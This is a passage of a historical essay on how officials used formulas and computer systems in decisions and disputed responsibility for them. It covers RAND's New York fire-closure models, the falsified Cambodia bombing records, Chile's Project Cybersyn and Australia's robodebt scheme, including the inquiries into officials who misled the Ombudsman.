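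McNamara signed the decisions and defended them before Congress, so he did not use a machine to avoid responsibility. But the method gave him an advantage in argument, because an admiral who objected to a figure needed his own analysts to challenge it. The calculation above shows only how to get 100 surviving missiles cheaply. It doesn't settle whether the country needs 100 or 20, the kind of question that the old bargaining had at least left open.

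### The New York fire models

In 1968 New York's mayor, John Lindsay, brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had developed much of systems analysis for the Air Force. The fire department badly needed help because alarms were rising, from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969. On a summer evening in the Bronx, about half the fire companies might already be out, and dispatchers could take five minutes or more to send anyone.

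RAND's analysts made a useful early finding about dispatching. In 1967 the fire department had stationed a new company, Engine 85, with the overworked Engine 82, hoping to halve its work. A year later they were the two busiest companies in the city. RAND's simulation traced this to a rule that dispatchers had to send three engines to an alarm if three were free, but could send one if they were not. The new engine therefore spent much of its time as an unneeded second or third engine at rubbish fires and false alarms. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe recounts this in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of a journalist's book that blames the closures on RAND and the fire chief, John O'Hagan. Wolfe, apparently a relative of the chief, is defending his reputation, but she quotes the RAND report at length.

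RAND's researchers also wrote the models that the city used to choose which companies to close. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, urban epidemiologists who obtained the RAND reports in 1973, became their fiercest critics. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, explain that the first model estimated the average time a company took to get from the firehouse to the alarm box:

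time = k × √(A ÷ (C − U))

Here A is the size of the area, C is the number of companies in it, U is the number out at other alarms, and k depends on how fast the engines travel. The analysts sorted the city's neighbourhoods into seven classes by fire hazard. An area with a shorter time than others in its class could lose companies.

Suppose two areas are in the same class, with k at 3 minutes per mile. One covers 4 square miles and has 20 companies, 10 of which are usually out, so the formula gives 1.9 minutes. The other covers 9 square miles and has 10 companies, one of which is usually out, so the formula gives 3 minutes. The first area looks better served, so it loses three companies. If fires there continue at the same rate, its time rises to 2.3 minutes, still the lower of the two. Yet more than half of its remaining companies are now usually out, compared with a tenth in the quieter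 area.

Fires therefore affect the formula only by keeping engines busy. The model left out deaths, injuries and damage, and it measured response time only until units reached the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace estimate that getting water on the fire took another two to ten minutes, and longer in crowded tenements. A second model, which the city used from 1975, estimated how much closing each company in an area would increase travel times. To build it, RAND timed 2,000 journeys by 15 units. Eleven of the units were in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine, the type of truck that pumps water. Wolfe replies that researchers have since confirmed the response-time study with GPS data. That addresses the complaint about the sample, but not the objection that travel time was the wrong thing to equalise.

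Ed Ignall, an analyst at RAND, raised that question in a memo in 1972 or 1973. He asked what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed comparing the damage in fire records with the distance the engines had travelled. Wallace and Wallace treat the memo as proof that the staff knew their work was unethical, but the passages they quote show only that Ignall wanted to test the model and listed good reasons why this would be hard. The first closures, which relied on the model, went ahead in November 1972 without such a test.

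### What the city told the courts

In that first round the city disbanded six companies and moved seven. Michael Maye, president of the firefighters' union, and other residents sued, arguing that the city was failing poor districts. In *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would go from 72 engines to 67. Judge Stewart refused to stop the changes, but found that the residents had raised substantial questions about discrimination, which he wanted resolved quickly.

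Two years later the city planned to close eight more companies, and residents sued again. The same court decided *Towns v. Beame* (1974) the day before the closures. Witnesses said that seven of the eight areas were at least 90% minority. Judge Cannella doubted this but assumed it for the sake of argument, so the city had to show that it had used racially neutral criteria. O'Hagan, by then also fire commissioner, swore that the changes rested on "objective analysis and sound fire protection principles". In his affidavit he described the RAND model and then said that "we" had selected companies within the areas the model identified.

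Cannella went further than O'Hagan had. He found that the city had chosen the eight companies "solely" on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and called their location "a fortuitous circumstance". His account left out the officials' part in the choice. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* quotes a description of senior chiefs using their judgment to take companies off a computer-assisted list, for sensible reasons such as a nearby hospital or good access to a highway.

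The claim had an effect when it was tested in court. In 1972 the court left the question of discrimination open, but in 1974 it found no serious question to pursue. The model was probably not decisive, though. Stewart had refused an injunction without mentioning any model, Cannella thought judges should not second-guess a city's budget, and the residents had brought no expert on population. The city also had to explain its method under oath, which most users of a formula don't have to do. But nobody had to explain why equal travel times were a fair goal for districts with very unequal numbers of fires.

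Outside court, according to Wallace and Wallace, the fire department and RAND presented the models as too complicated for citizens, although the hardest operation in them is a square root. When the couple challenged the models' quality, an official at the federal housing department, which was promoting them to other cities, replied in 1976 that the proper forum was "organizations of technical and scientific peers". That reply excluded the city council and the people who lived near the closed firehouses from judging the models.

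RAND bears less of the blame for this. Wolfe points out that its reports listed their own limitations and that its staff were not present when the department made its decisions. Modellers who publish caveats are hardly helping officials avoid responsibility, though an official can still avoid it by leaving the caveats out.

### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

Wallace and Wallace say the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings that directly and indirectly killed thousands of people. Penguin Random House, the publisher of Flood's *The Fires*, attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people to the withdrawal of fire protection. Wolfe counters that between 1965 and 1977 the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. She adds that the department gave 32 companies in poor neighbourhoods a sixth firefighter when crews elsewhere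 had five, and that fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 289 in 1976.

Her starting date helps her case. The Bronx gained many of its companies between 1967 and 1970, before the first cuts, so the totals hide what the city later removed. But the dates also weaken her opponents' case. Wallace and Wallace themselves say that fires began to spread like a contagion in 1968, four years before the first closures, and people had been leaving the Bronx since the 1950s, so the closures can't have started the crisis. Structural fires in the city rose from about 47,500 in 1969 to 56,800 in 1976, which is consistent with the cuts making things worse but also with a trend already under way. The charge that the city removed companies from districts that needed them is much better supported than the charge that a formula caused those districts to burn.

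Politics also affected which closures lasted. Wallace and Wallace report that the companies the city later reopened were mostly in integrated, economically mixed areas, where residents had the influence to fight the closures and could enlist experts to challenge the models.

### Weizenbaum and the bombing of Cambodia

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, feared that people would obey computers they didn't understand. He had seen how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he warned that some systems had grown so complicated that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" Rosenberg (1980) quotes this passage in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis Weizenbaum supervised.

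American B-52s secretly bombed Cambodia, a country the United States recognised as neutral, from March 1969 to May 1970, according to The Nation. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum writes that the Pentagon's computers turned genuine reports of the strikes into false ones, and that high officials who read the output believed it because it came from a computer. He also reports, secondhand, that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained of having become a slave to the computers. Moorer did testify about false reports of bombing in Indochina, telling senators on 9 August 1973 that they went back to 1966, according to a photograph caption in UPI's *The Nixon Presidency* (1973). Beside him, the deputy defence secretary, William Clements, said it was all a mistake.

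It's hard to see how the computers could have enslaved anyone here. In *Cambodia*, Hersh (1983) describes how Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had an Air Force colonel brief him on the bombing options. The Nation attributes the deception procedure to Kissinger. The false records also depended on people in the field. Major Hal Knight, for example, burned the true target papers at a radar station and reported targets in South Vietnam instead. The Pentagon acknowledged that Nixon and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had authorised the raids. Laird and Kissinger denied knowing about the falsified records (*Senate begins investigations into secret bombing of Cambodia*).

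The example therefore fits Weizenbaum's 1972 warning badly, because he was warning about programs nobody understands, and the people who falsified these reports understood what they were doing. In the book he made the harsher point that officials had been caught by lies they had told the machines to produce. If he reported Moorer correctly, the admiral made an excuse after the fact, as Air Canada did about its chatbot, and it persuaded few people. The Senate hearings exposed the secrecy anyway. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee rejected an article of impeachment over the bombing by 26 votes to 12, after debating the president's war powers and what Congress had been told.

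## Was Chile's Project Cybersyn presented as neutral?

Between 1971 and 1973 Chile's socialist government built a computer system to help manage its nationalised industries. Unlike the Soviet cyberneticians, its designer, the British management consultant Stafford Beer, did not claim to stand above politics. In *Brain of the Firm*, he calls scientific neutrality "bogus" and holds himself accountable for his part in the work. He wrote this some years after the coup that ended the project, and it is partly a defence of his own conduct. The papers he quotes from the time mostly support his account. But many of his colleagues thought of the system as a technical matter, and Beer sometimes claimed that science supported his politics.

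### What Beer and Flores built

Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 with just over a third of the vote, intending to make the country socialist by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, according to *Project Cybersyn*, by the historian Eden Medina. Many foreign managers left, some with the order books, and workers' committees had to run the factories. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state agency in charge of nationalisation. He had taught cybernetics and helped found one of the parties in Allende's coalition. In July 1971 he wrote to Beer for advice.

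Beer specialised in management cybernetics, which applies the study of feedback to organisations. He compared a well-run firm to a body, in which a hand adjusts its grip on a cup without conscious decision and the person notices only if the cup starts to slip. Likewise, Beer wanted each factory to correct its own problems, and each level of management to hear only about problems that the level below could not solve. Dan Davies later developed his idea of accountability sinks partly from this work.

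Beer reached Santiago on 4 November 1971. Eight days later he had Allende's approval for a four-part plan that became Project Cybersyn, short for "cybernetic synergy".

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybernet | Telex machines, which send typed messages, to connect factories with Santiago | Worked from March 1972 |
| Cyberstride | Software to check daily factory figures for signs of change | A temporary version ran from March 1972, and the permanent one produced its first printout that November |
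| Checo | A simulation of the economy for trying out policies | Stayed experimental, and its own team did not rely on the results |
| Operations room | Screens and controls for people making decisions together | Ready for trials in January 1973, but not yet linked to the rest |

Chile could afford little new equipment. The telex network started with 400 machines that an earlier government had bought and never installed, and the national computer centre could spare time on only one of its four mainframes. The operations room was the most advanced-looking part of the system, but it did the least. It was a hexagon ten metres across, with screens on the walls and large knobs in the arms of the chairs, and staff had to change the warning displays by hand. By October 1972 the system covered 60% or 70% of nationalised industry (Beer gave both figures), though the team had not yet calibrated many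 of the measurements.

### How a warning travelled

Suppose a nationalised cotton mill reports its output every day. CORFO's engineers have drawn a flow chart of the mill and agreed two reference figures with its committee. Capability is what the mill could make now if everything ran well, say 1,000 metres of cloth. Potentiality is what it could make after investment, say 1,600 metres. One day it makes 800 metres, and the software calculates three ratios:

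- productivity = actual ÷ capability = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80
- latency = capability ÷ potentiality = 1,000 ÷ 1,600 = 0.625
- performance = productivity × latency = 0.50

Low productivity points to a problem that the mill could fix itself, and low latency to a lack of investment.

The next day the mill makes only 600 metres, and productivity falls to 0.60. The program first checks whether the figure is plausible. It then compares the fall with the mill's earlier figures and estimates whether it is ordinary variation, a one-off, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. If the change looks real, the computer warns only the mill. If the mill doesn't recover within a fixed time, say five days, the computer automatically warns the firm it belongs to. The firm gets its own deadline, and after that the warning goes to a committee for the textile sector, then to one of four branches of industry, and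 finally to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a warning ever got that far, because every level below would have failed.

People made choices at every step. Engineers picked ten or a dozen measurements for each factory. Beer wanted to include absenteeism as a rough guide to morale, but a minister could as easily read it as a guide to discipline. The program detected changes, so a mill that had always done badly would set off no warning. The recovery time determined how soon outsiders learned of a problem, and Beer saw that the system "could become oppressive" at this point. He therefore told the engineers to set the recovery times with the workers' agreement. But he made the later warnings automatic, so a committee could not stop them once the recovery time had passed, because he expected some managers to be too lazy or corrupt to ask for help.

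It is doubtful how much say the committees had in practice. Beer argued that nobody was better qualified to model a factory than the people who worked there, but he admitted that the engineers, who tended to be condescending towards workers, did not always consult them as he had intended. Medina describes research staff choosing the measurements and the acceptable range for each. Discretion moved towards the system's designers, as it did when Dutch officials computerised student grants, although in Chile the designers were supposed to share it.

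### The October strike

Cybersyn's software, Cyberstride, only warned managers that a figure had changed. It did not decide what any factory should make, whereas Glushkov had wanted OGAS to recalculate the Soviet plan. The popular picture of Cybersyn is of a few men ruling an economy from a room full of screens. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes the purpose of the operations room as letting "powerful men" decide on production, labour and transport in real time, and has soldiers finding it in the presidential palace after the coup. The room was never in the palace; Allende ordered the team to move it there on 8 September 1973, but they had only finished the drawings by the time of the coup three days later.

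The project came closest to central command in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike and many shopkeepers joined them, hoping to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre next to the telex room, with eight sections for matters such as transport and food, each run by someone from the project. About 2,000 messages a day came in about which roads were open and where trucks and fuel were. Two senior members of the team organised a way to separate the messages that needed an immediate decision from those that only added to the general picture.

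Beer says an unnamed senior minister told colleagues that the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without these tools. Medina agrees that the network helped the government survive. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, according to Beer, the government kept supplies of fuel and essential food at their usual levels with between 10% and 30% of the normal fleet. But the network could not protect the drivers who kept working, and by mid-August 20 people had died in attacks on trucks, buses and trains.

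These successes owed more to telex machines and tired staff than to forecasting software. They also made it hard to claim the network was neutral, because the government was openly using it to defeat its opponents.

The strike divided the two founders. Flores came to think Cybersyn could do nothing about inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of a coup. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption, and urged the government to publicise the system as an achievement of Chilean socialism.

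### Political to some, technical to others

Beer made a political case to Allende from the beginning. When they met in November 1971, Allende wanted to be sure the plans would decentralise power, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. Beer drew him a diagram of the system with the president at the top. When Beer pointed to that position, expecting Allende to recognise himself, Allende said "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people). In May 1972 Beer became the project's scientific director, and Flores was its political director.

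The written plan was much drier, with the stated objective of a "preliminary system of information and regulation for the industrial economy" and no mention of socialism there. Flores had also written of "scientific views on management" in his first letter to Beer. In steel, energy and copper, where experienced managers were still in charge and the politics was most delicate, Beer sought each management's cooperation separately.

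The project also hired its engineers for their professional ability, whatever their politics. Beer would have preferred people committed to the cause, but he writes that Flores could not risk accusations of partiality. This is the clearest sign that anyone on the project used neutrality as protection against blame. But the neutrality was that of the staff rather than the computer, and Flores had good reason to want competent engineers anyway.

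Many of the engineers thought of themselves as politically neutral. On 2 September 1972, at a meeting in Los Andes, Beer and Flores explained the project's political aims at length, and the staff learned that all future statements about it had to acknowledge those aims. Some staff members were distressed. Flores was about to join the economics ministry and needed to make the project public. So for the first ten months, its leaders had let much of the staff treat a socialist project as ordinary engineering.

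Beer's most political message was the one to the public. He wrote a booklet, *Five Principles for the People*, and persuaded the folk singer Ángel Parra to write a song whose chorus called for stopping those who did not want the people to win. He also drafted a recorded talk for visitors to the operations room. His colleagues argued over the Spanish version because they could not agree whether it was for ministers, bureaucrats or workers.

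Beer sometimes claimed that science supported his position too. Medina traces Cybersyn partly to his earlier idea of a "Liberty Machine", a government in which expert knowledge, rather than bureaucratic politics, would guide policy. In a lecture in February 1973 he said of the devolution of power, "The government made their revolution about it; I find it good cybernetics." Someone who opposed the revolution could reject the political reason and still have to answer the scientific one, which sounds like a research finding. But whether workers should control a factory depends on whom people trust and what they want the factory to achieve, and a theory of feedback can't settle that. Still, Beer gave both reasons in the same sentence, so he did not use the scientific one to hide the political one.

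### The press dispute of 1973

Opposition interests dominated the Chilean press, so Flores wanted to announce Cybersyn in London and Santiago at the same time, hoping foreign coverage would keep Chilean reporters closer to the facts. After a small newsletter leaked the story, the British newspaper the *Observer* published an article headlined "Chile run by computer" on 7 January 1973, before the planned announcement. Three days later, Beer was still trying to fix a screen in the operations room. Newspapers in Colombia, Argentina and Chile copied the story and added their own speculation.

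Beer urged the government to hold a press launch and show the operations room on television. The objection was that the room would then need twenty armed guards against sabotage. The government changed its mind at least once a day for a week and in the end did nothing.

Beer went ahead with the English half of the announcement, a February lecture in Brighton. He said that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and that the system's tools were the people's, designed for Chilean workers and in consultation with them. Critics in the Chilean opposition called the system a new form of surveillance that would lead to more government control and abuse. By April two British journals had also attacked Beer personally, in articles he describes as hysteria.

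The design gives some support to Beer's claim about devolving power. Each level of management received reports only on its own figures, unless the level below missed a deadline. Firms sent up summary figures agreed in advance, and a factory could add its own measurement without telling anyone what it was. A minister using the system as Beer intended would not have seen an individual mill's daily output.

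The critics also had a case, since factories all over the country sent their figures to a computer in Santiago. Beer meant the program to discard the figures after analysing them, but for the time being the team arranged to store them so that they could be compared with the government's economic plan. According to the architecture magazine KoozArch, Flores himself saw management cybernetics as a way for the state to increase its control of nationalised industry and raise output. The safeguards for factories also depended on the government's willingness to keep them, since whoever ran the computer could have changed the deadlines or sent the figures to someone else.

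### Whether the tools were socialist

Beer recognised this danger. In a paper for his colleagues in April 1973, he wrote that the team had achieved its technical aims and might yet get managers to use the results. He was unsure whether they had helped the people, and said they were not going to get the new system of government they wanted. He warned that if others took the invention apart and kept only some of the tools, those tools could become "instruments of oppression". In late July he received messages from the political opposition that praised Cybersyn as the best project of Allende's government and suggested that a successor government would continue it without the worker participation.

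*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) examines how the system's structure reflected the government's socialist ideology. If Beer's account is accurate, his opponents thought the system could be separated from that ideology. The ratios and warnings would have worked just as well for a government that appointed every manager and gave workers no say. The socialist part was mainly the rule that workers should agree the limits and use the operations room, and a new government could have dropped that rule without changing the software. When Beer asked Allende how much control of the nationalised economy he expected workers to have, he answered "*El máximo*". The coup on 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out how much control they would have got.

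Neither Beer nor Medina describes a minister blaming the computer for a decision. The project does less well on Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum that can ask questions. Beer thought it made no sense to invite the political opposition to take part, and he describes the policy towards the public before 1973 as silence rather than secrecy. When an academic at the Brighton lecture asked how Cybersyn related to the planning agencies in Santiago, Beer would say only that it came under CORFO. The government could hardly have presented Cybersyn to its opponents as a neutral machine during the project's first year, because it had barely told them that the project existed.

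## How did Australian officials defend robodebt?

Australian ministers defended robodebt as accurate, lawful, long established and good for the budget. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used tax records to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Ministers hardly ever called it impartial, so it is a weaker example of a neutrality claim than its name suggests. Their claims still discouraged scrutiny, because anyone who believed them had no reason to ask who had decided that a person's yearly income could prove a debt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

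### How the scheme worked

Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, was then part of the Department of Human Services. A separate Department of Social Services handled policy and the law. A person's benefit depends on their earnings in each fortnight, which they report to Centrelink. Employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker over a longer period, which can be the whole financial year.

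Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the royal commission's overview, which describes how Human Services used tax data before robodebt. A mismatch between the tax data and the department's records was only a reason to open a file. Each year staff picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

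Robodebt kept the matching but removed most of the steps that followed. A letter told the person to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer spread the total evenly over every fortnight in the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit, and the department demanded the difference plus a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee.

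Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no wages. Under a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer has reported only her total earnings for the year.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
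| Wages in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit to withdraw in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 |
| Debt | A$0 | 13 × 450 = A$5,850 |

With the penalty, the department would ask her for A$6,435, although she had reported her earnings correctly and owed nothing. Confirming online that she had earned A$26,000 would not have helped, because the department averaged confirmed totals too, without warning people. She had to prove which fortnights she had worked, perhaps five years earlier, but Centrelink's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the computer would have put all the wages in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt.

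The formula treated everyone alike, as the alphabetical queue for online lessons did in Toronto, but it gave wrong results for people with irregular work. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis by the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who found that almost none of the recipients who worked had completely stable earnings. Students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Austaxpolicy notes.

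Officials also made it hard to reach a person who could correct the mistake. The predicted savings depended on using few staff, so they deliberately left the compliance section's phone number off the letters and told officers to send callers back to the website. Only about 40% of people had responded in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect to average most people's income by default. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

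### What ministers said in January 2017

The government was open about its political aim. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May's budget included the scheme in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers had once handled in a year. By Christmas, many news reports featured people who could show that their debts were wrong.

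Alan Tudge, the human services minister, was on leave, so the first defence came from Christian Porter, who now held Morrison's old post as social services minister. Porter gave a radio interview on 3 January (Department of Human Services, 2017) and, around the same time, told a press conference that the system was "working exceptionally well" (*Centrelink Debt*). He said the department had completed 169,000 reviews, 80% of them had ended in a debt, and only 276 people had complained.

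Porter treated the 80% as proof that the information pointing to an overpayment had been correct in those cases. But the department raised a debt whenever someone failed to reply, so the figure counted everyone who had not persuaded it not to. The woman in the example would have been included in the 80% if she had moved house and never seen the letter. Porter also cited the fact that the department had needed documents in only 2.2% of cases as a sign of how easy the process was. That also means the department decided all but about 3,700 of the 169,000 cases without requiring a payslip or any other document.

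The complaint figure was also a poor test, since people who hadn't heard of their debt could not complain about it. SBS News reported that Porter declined to say how many people were challenging the letters.

Reporters asked directly about averaging. Porter told the radio station 2GB "that issue doesn't arise", because the department compared two totals for the same period (transcript, *Centrelink Debt Recovery 2GB*). But for the woman in the example, the tax office's total covered a year, while Centrelink's covered only the half in which she had no job. Comparing them produced a discrepancy of A$26,000 without any misreporting.

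In the same interview Porter said that the check had been happening "for many years" and that its basis "has always been the same". The data matching was old, but officers no longer checked each file before raising a debt, and the person now had to disprove the debt. Porter also described the first letter as "not a debt letter" and "certainly not threatening". The letter demanded no money, but it told people that they needed to respond, without citing any legal power to require this. Failing to respond led to a debt, a penalty and often a debt collector.

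Tudge returned to work and gave the same defence on 11 January. "The system is working," he said, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink saga* (2017). Critics pointed out that one person in five had been able to explain the discrepancy. In SBS News' *Centrelink system is working*, Tudge denies that this was a 20% error rate and calls it "the system working as intended". He had a point, because a letter asking for an explanation isn't an error merely because a good explanation exists. But his argument only works if someone had checked the cases of the other four in five people.

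Ministers were most eager to claim that the scheme saved money. Porter said that it was on track to recover A$4 billion in four years and was helping the government "get back to surplus". He also described A$300 million as already repaid, though by his own account that was the value of the debts raised. According to the royal commission's final figures, reported by InQueensland (2023), the government had expected savings of A$4.7 billion, but the scheme delivered A$406 million at a cost of A$971 million.

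None of this amounts to a neutrality claim. Porter came fairly close to one when he called the process "organised, fair and procedural". Tudge came closer when he told ABC Radio that the unions and welfare groups criticising the scheme had "a philosophical objection" to widespread checks, according to SBS News. This made the critics look political and the scheme look like ordinary administration. In a letter to a newspaper, Tudge described "integrity in welfare payments" as core business and reminded readers that they could appeal for free.

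### What the departments already knew

In late 2014 Social Services' own lawyers advised that the law required the department to look at what people had actually earned in each fortnight, and that averaging their earnings might not comply. In February 2015 Human Services proposed the scheme to ministers in a minute that mentioned the need for legislation. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the changes to policy and law.

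By 3 March the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It no longer mentioned averaging, and it falsely said that the government would assess income as before. The number of reviews was the same and the expected savings had barely changed. The royal commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. A bill would have meant asking parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years before, and the commission was sure that parliament and the public would have resisted.

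Warnings kept arriving after the scheme began.

| When | Who warned the departments | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, told Tudge that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme in the media |
| While the scheme ran | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Human Services reworked those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income |
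| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | The departments never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said Human Services had no legal basis for the debt of a woman named Masterton, who had gone to court | Human Services set out to recalculate her debt as nil, hoping to end the case, and sought advice from the Solicitor-General |
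| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, agreed that averaging could not prove a debt | The government settled the next case, Amato, and in November stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

Tudge had offered appeals as a safeguard, and some people who appealed to the tribunal won. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing that the reasoning behind it had already failed. If the department disagreed with the tribunal, it could have appealed to a higher level and got a ruling that applied more widely. Instead, it complied with each decision in that one case and ignored the tribunal's reasoning.

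### Misleading colleagues and the Ombudsman

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry that covered whether the scheme was legal. Social Services sent him a new opinion from one of its lawyers but not the 2014 advice. The new opinion said that the department could average "as a last resort" and cited no legislation or case to support this. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials supplied it and told him, incorrectly, that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

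In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials quoted that report to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee. When the Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, officials put him off, and Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

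The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog that can also compel evidence. It published its findings on 11 March 2026, after hearing from more than 40 witnesses, and found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out what they did:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging. He admitted to investigators that he had always known it would, and that he had written the changes that made the proposal look otherwise.
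- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the first reply to the Ombudsman in 2017. The second reply, which she knew to be misleading, said that the scheme had changed since the advice and that Social Services no longer thought it needed legislation.

The commission accepted that Withnell might by then have come to believe that the scheme needed no new law, and did not find that he had meant to deceive the cabinet committee. It also concluded that neither case could go to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use the admissions the two had made to the commission's investigators.

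These deceptions explain more about robodebt than the software does. The calculation is a division that anyone could have done on paper. In 2015, Human Services staff ran a manual version of the scheme and raised debts from the tax data whenever someone failed to respond. The online system sometimes deleted income that a person had declared, and it could count one employer twice when two records spelled the name differently. Even if programmers had fixed those faults, the woman in the example would still have received her bill, because officials had asked for averaging.

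Automation made the harm much larger. It let the department go from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, and it removed the officer who might have noticed that a recipient had no job in the fortnights in question. But the decision to treat an average as proof came first, and the government had ordinary means of stopping it. Social Services could have insisted on a bill, and cabinet or parliament could have refused one. Later, the Ombudsman could have told the public that the government's own lawyers had doubted the scheme.

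More openness about the algorithm would probably have made little difference. By December 2016, critics had worked out that the department was averaging income and could explain why this was wrong. They did not know that Social Services had received legal advice against it two years earlier. Mark Bovens's definition of accountability depends on an actor explaining its conduct to a forum, and here the explanation was false. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommends that such legal advice accompany the relevant proposal to cabinet.

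The Ombudsman bears some responsibility too, because he was a fairly weak check on the officials who misled him. He eventually received the 2014 advice, with an explanation that the royal commission said "made no sense", but still left the question of legal authority out of his report.

### The ministers' own defence

Tudge told the royal commission that he had tried to improve the scheme where he could, but that it was based on cabinet decisions "which I didn't have the authority to overturn". According to The New Daily (2023), he said he had first considered whether the scheme was legal after reading about a court case in the newspaper. A minister who can't overturn a cabinet decision alone can still take it back to cabinet and ask for legal advice. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that Tudge did not review the scheme although he knew of two deaths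 possibly related to it.

Tudge's public tone on fraud also did not fit the figures his office had. His adviser received a brief on 6 December 2016 that put fraud at 0.1% of the welfare debt raised in the previous financial year, according to the part of the commission's report reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices. Five weeks later, Tudge warned in an interview about the scheme that the government would track down people who deliberately defrauded the system and that they could go to jail. The warning was accurate about fraudsters, but the scheme's targets were overwhelmingly not accused of fraud. Tudge did not specifically recall the brief.

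Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, reading out the commission's finding that Porter should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it held. On the evidence, that makes Porter negligent rather than dishonest about the law. Shorten also read out a harsher finding about Stuart Robert, who took over responsibility for the scheme in 2019. Robert had argued that a cabinet minister must support government policy in public, but the commission found that he had gone further and cited figures "which he knew could not be right".

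One of the better defences of the ministers applies only after April 2017, when an independent official reported that the scheme's rules followed the law. The ministers had no obvious reason to know that departments had misled him. But Porter and Tudge made their strongest claims in January 2017, three months before that report. The royal commission said that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, and that the government chose to "double down".

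Morrison's conduct is the most disputed. He maintained that officials had told him this kind of averaging was an established practice, but the royal commission rejected that evidence as untrue. A previously sealed chapter of its report, which the government released in March 2026, said he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to see that cabinet was properly informed and the scheme was lawful. The anti-corruption commission cleared him the same week. Its deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, did not accept that he should have noticed the proposal was misleading, and found no breach of "any personal obligation of honesty or good faith", in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), an outlet hostile to him.

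The two bodies were partly answering different questions. Kilgour had to decide whether Morrison was corrupt under a particular statute, and a minister can do the job badly without being corrupt. But the two bodies also disagree about what Morrison should have seen. He had agreed in February that his officials would work on changes to the law, and by March the proposal said none were needed. He may well have supposed the lawyers had settled the matter, but he could have asked them.

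These men pointed to cabinet, their departments or their duty to support government policy, rather than blaming the computer. Christopher Hood would call these agency strategies because they move responsibility to other people. Ministers had earlier defended the scheme by quoting percentages from the software.

### Courts, compensation and who paid

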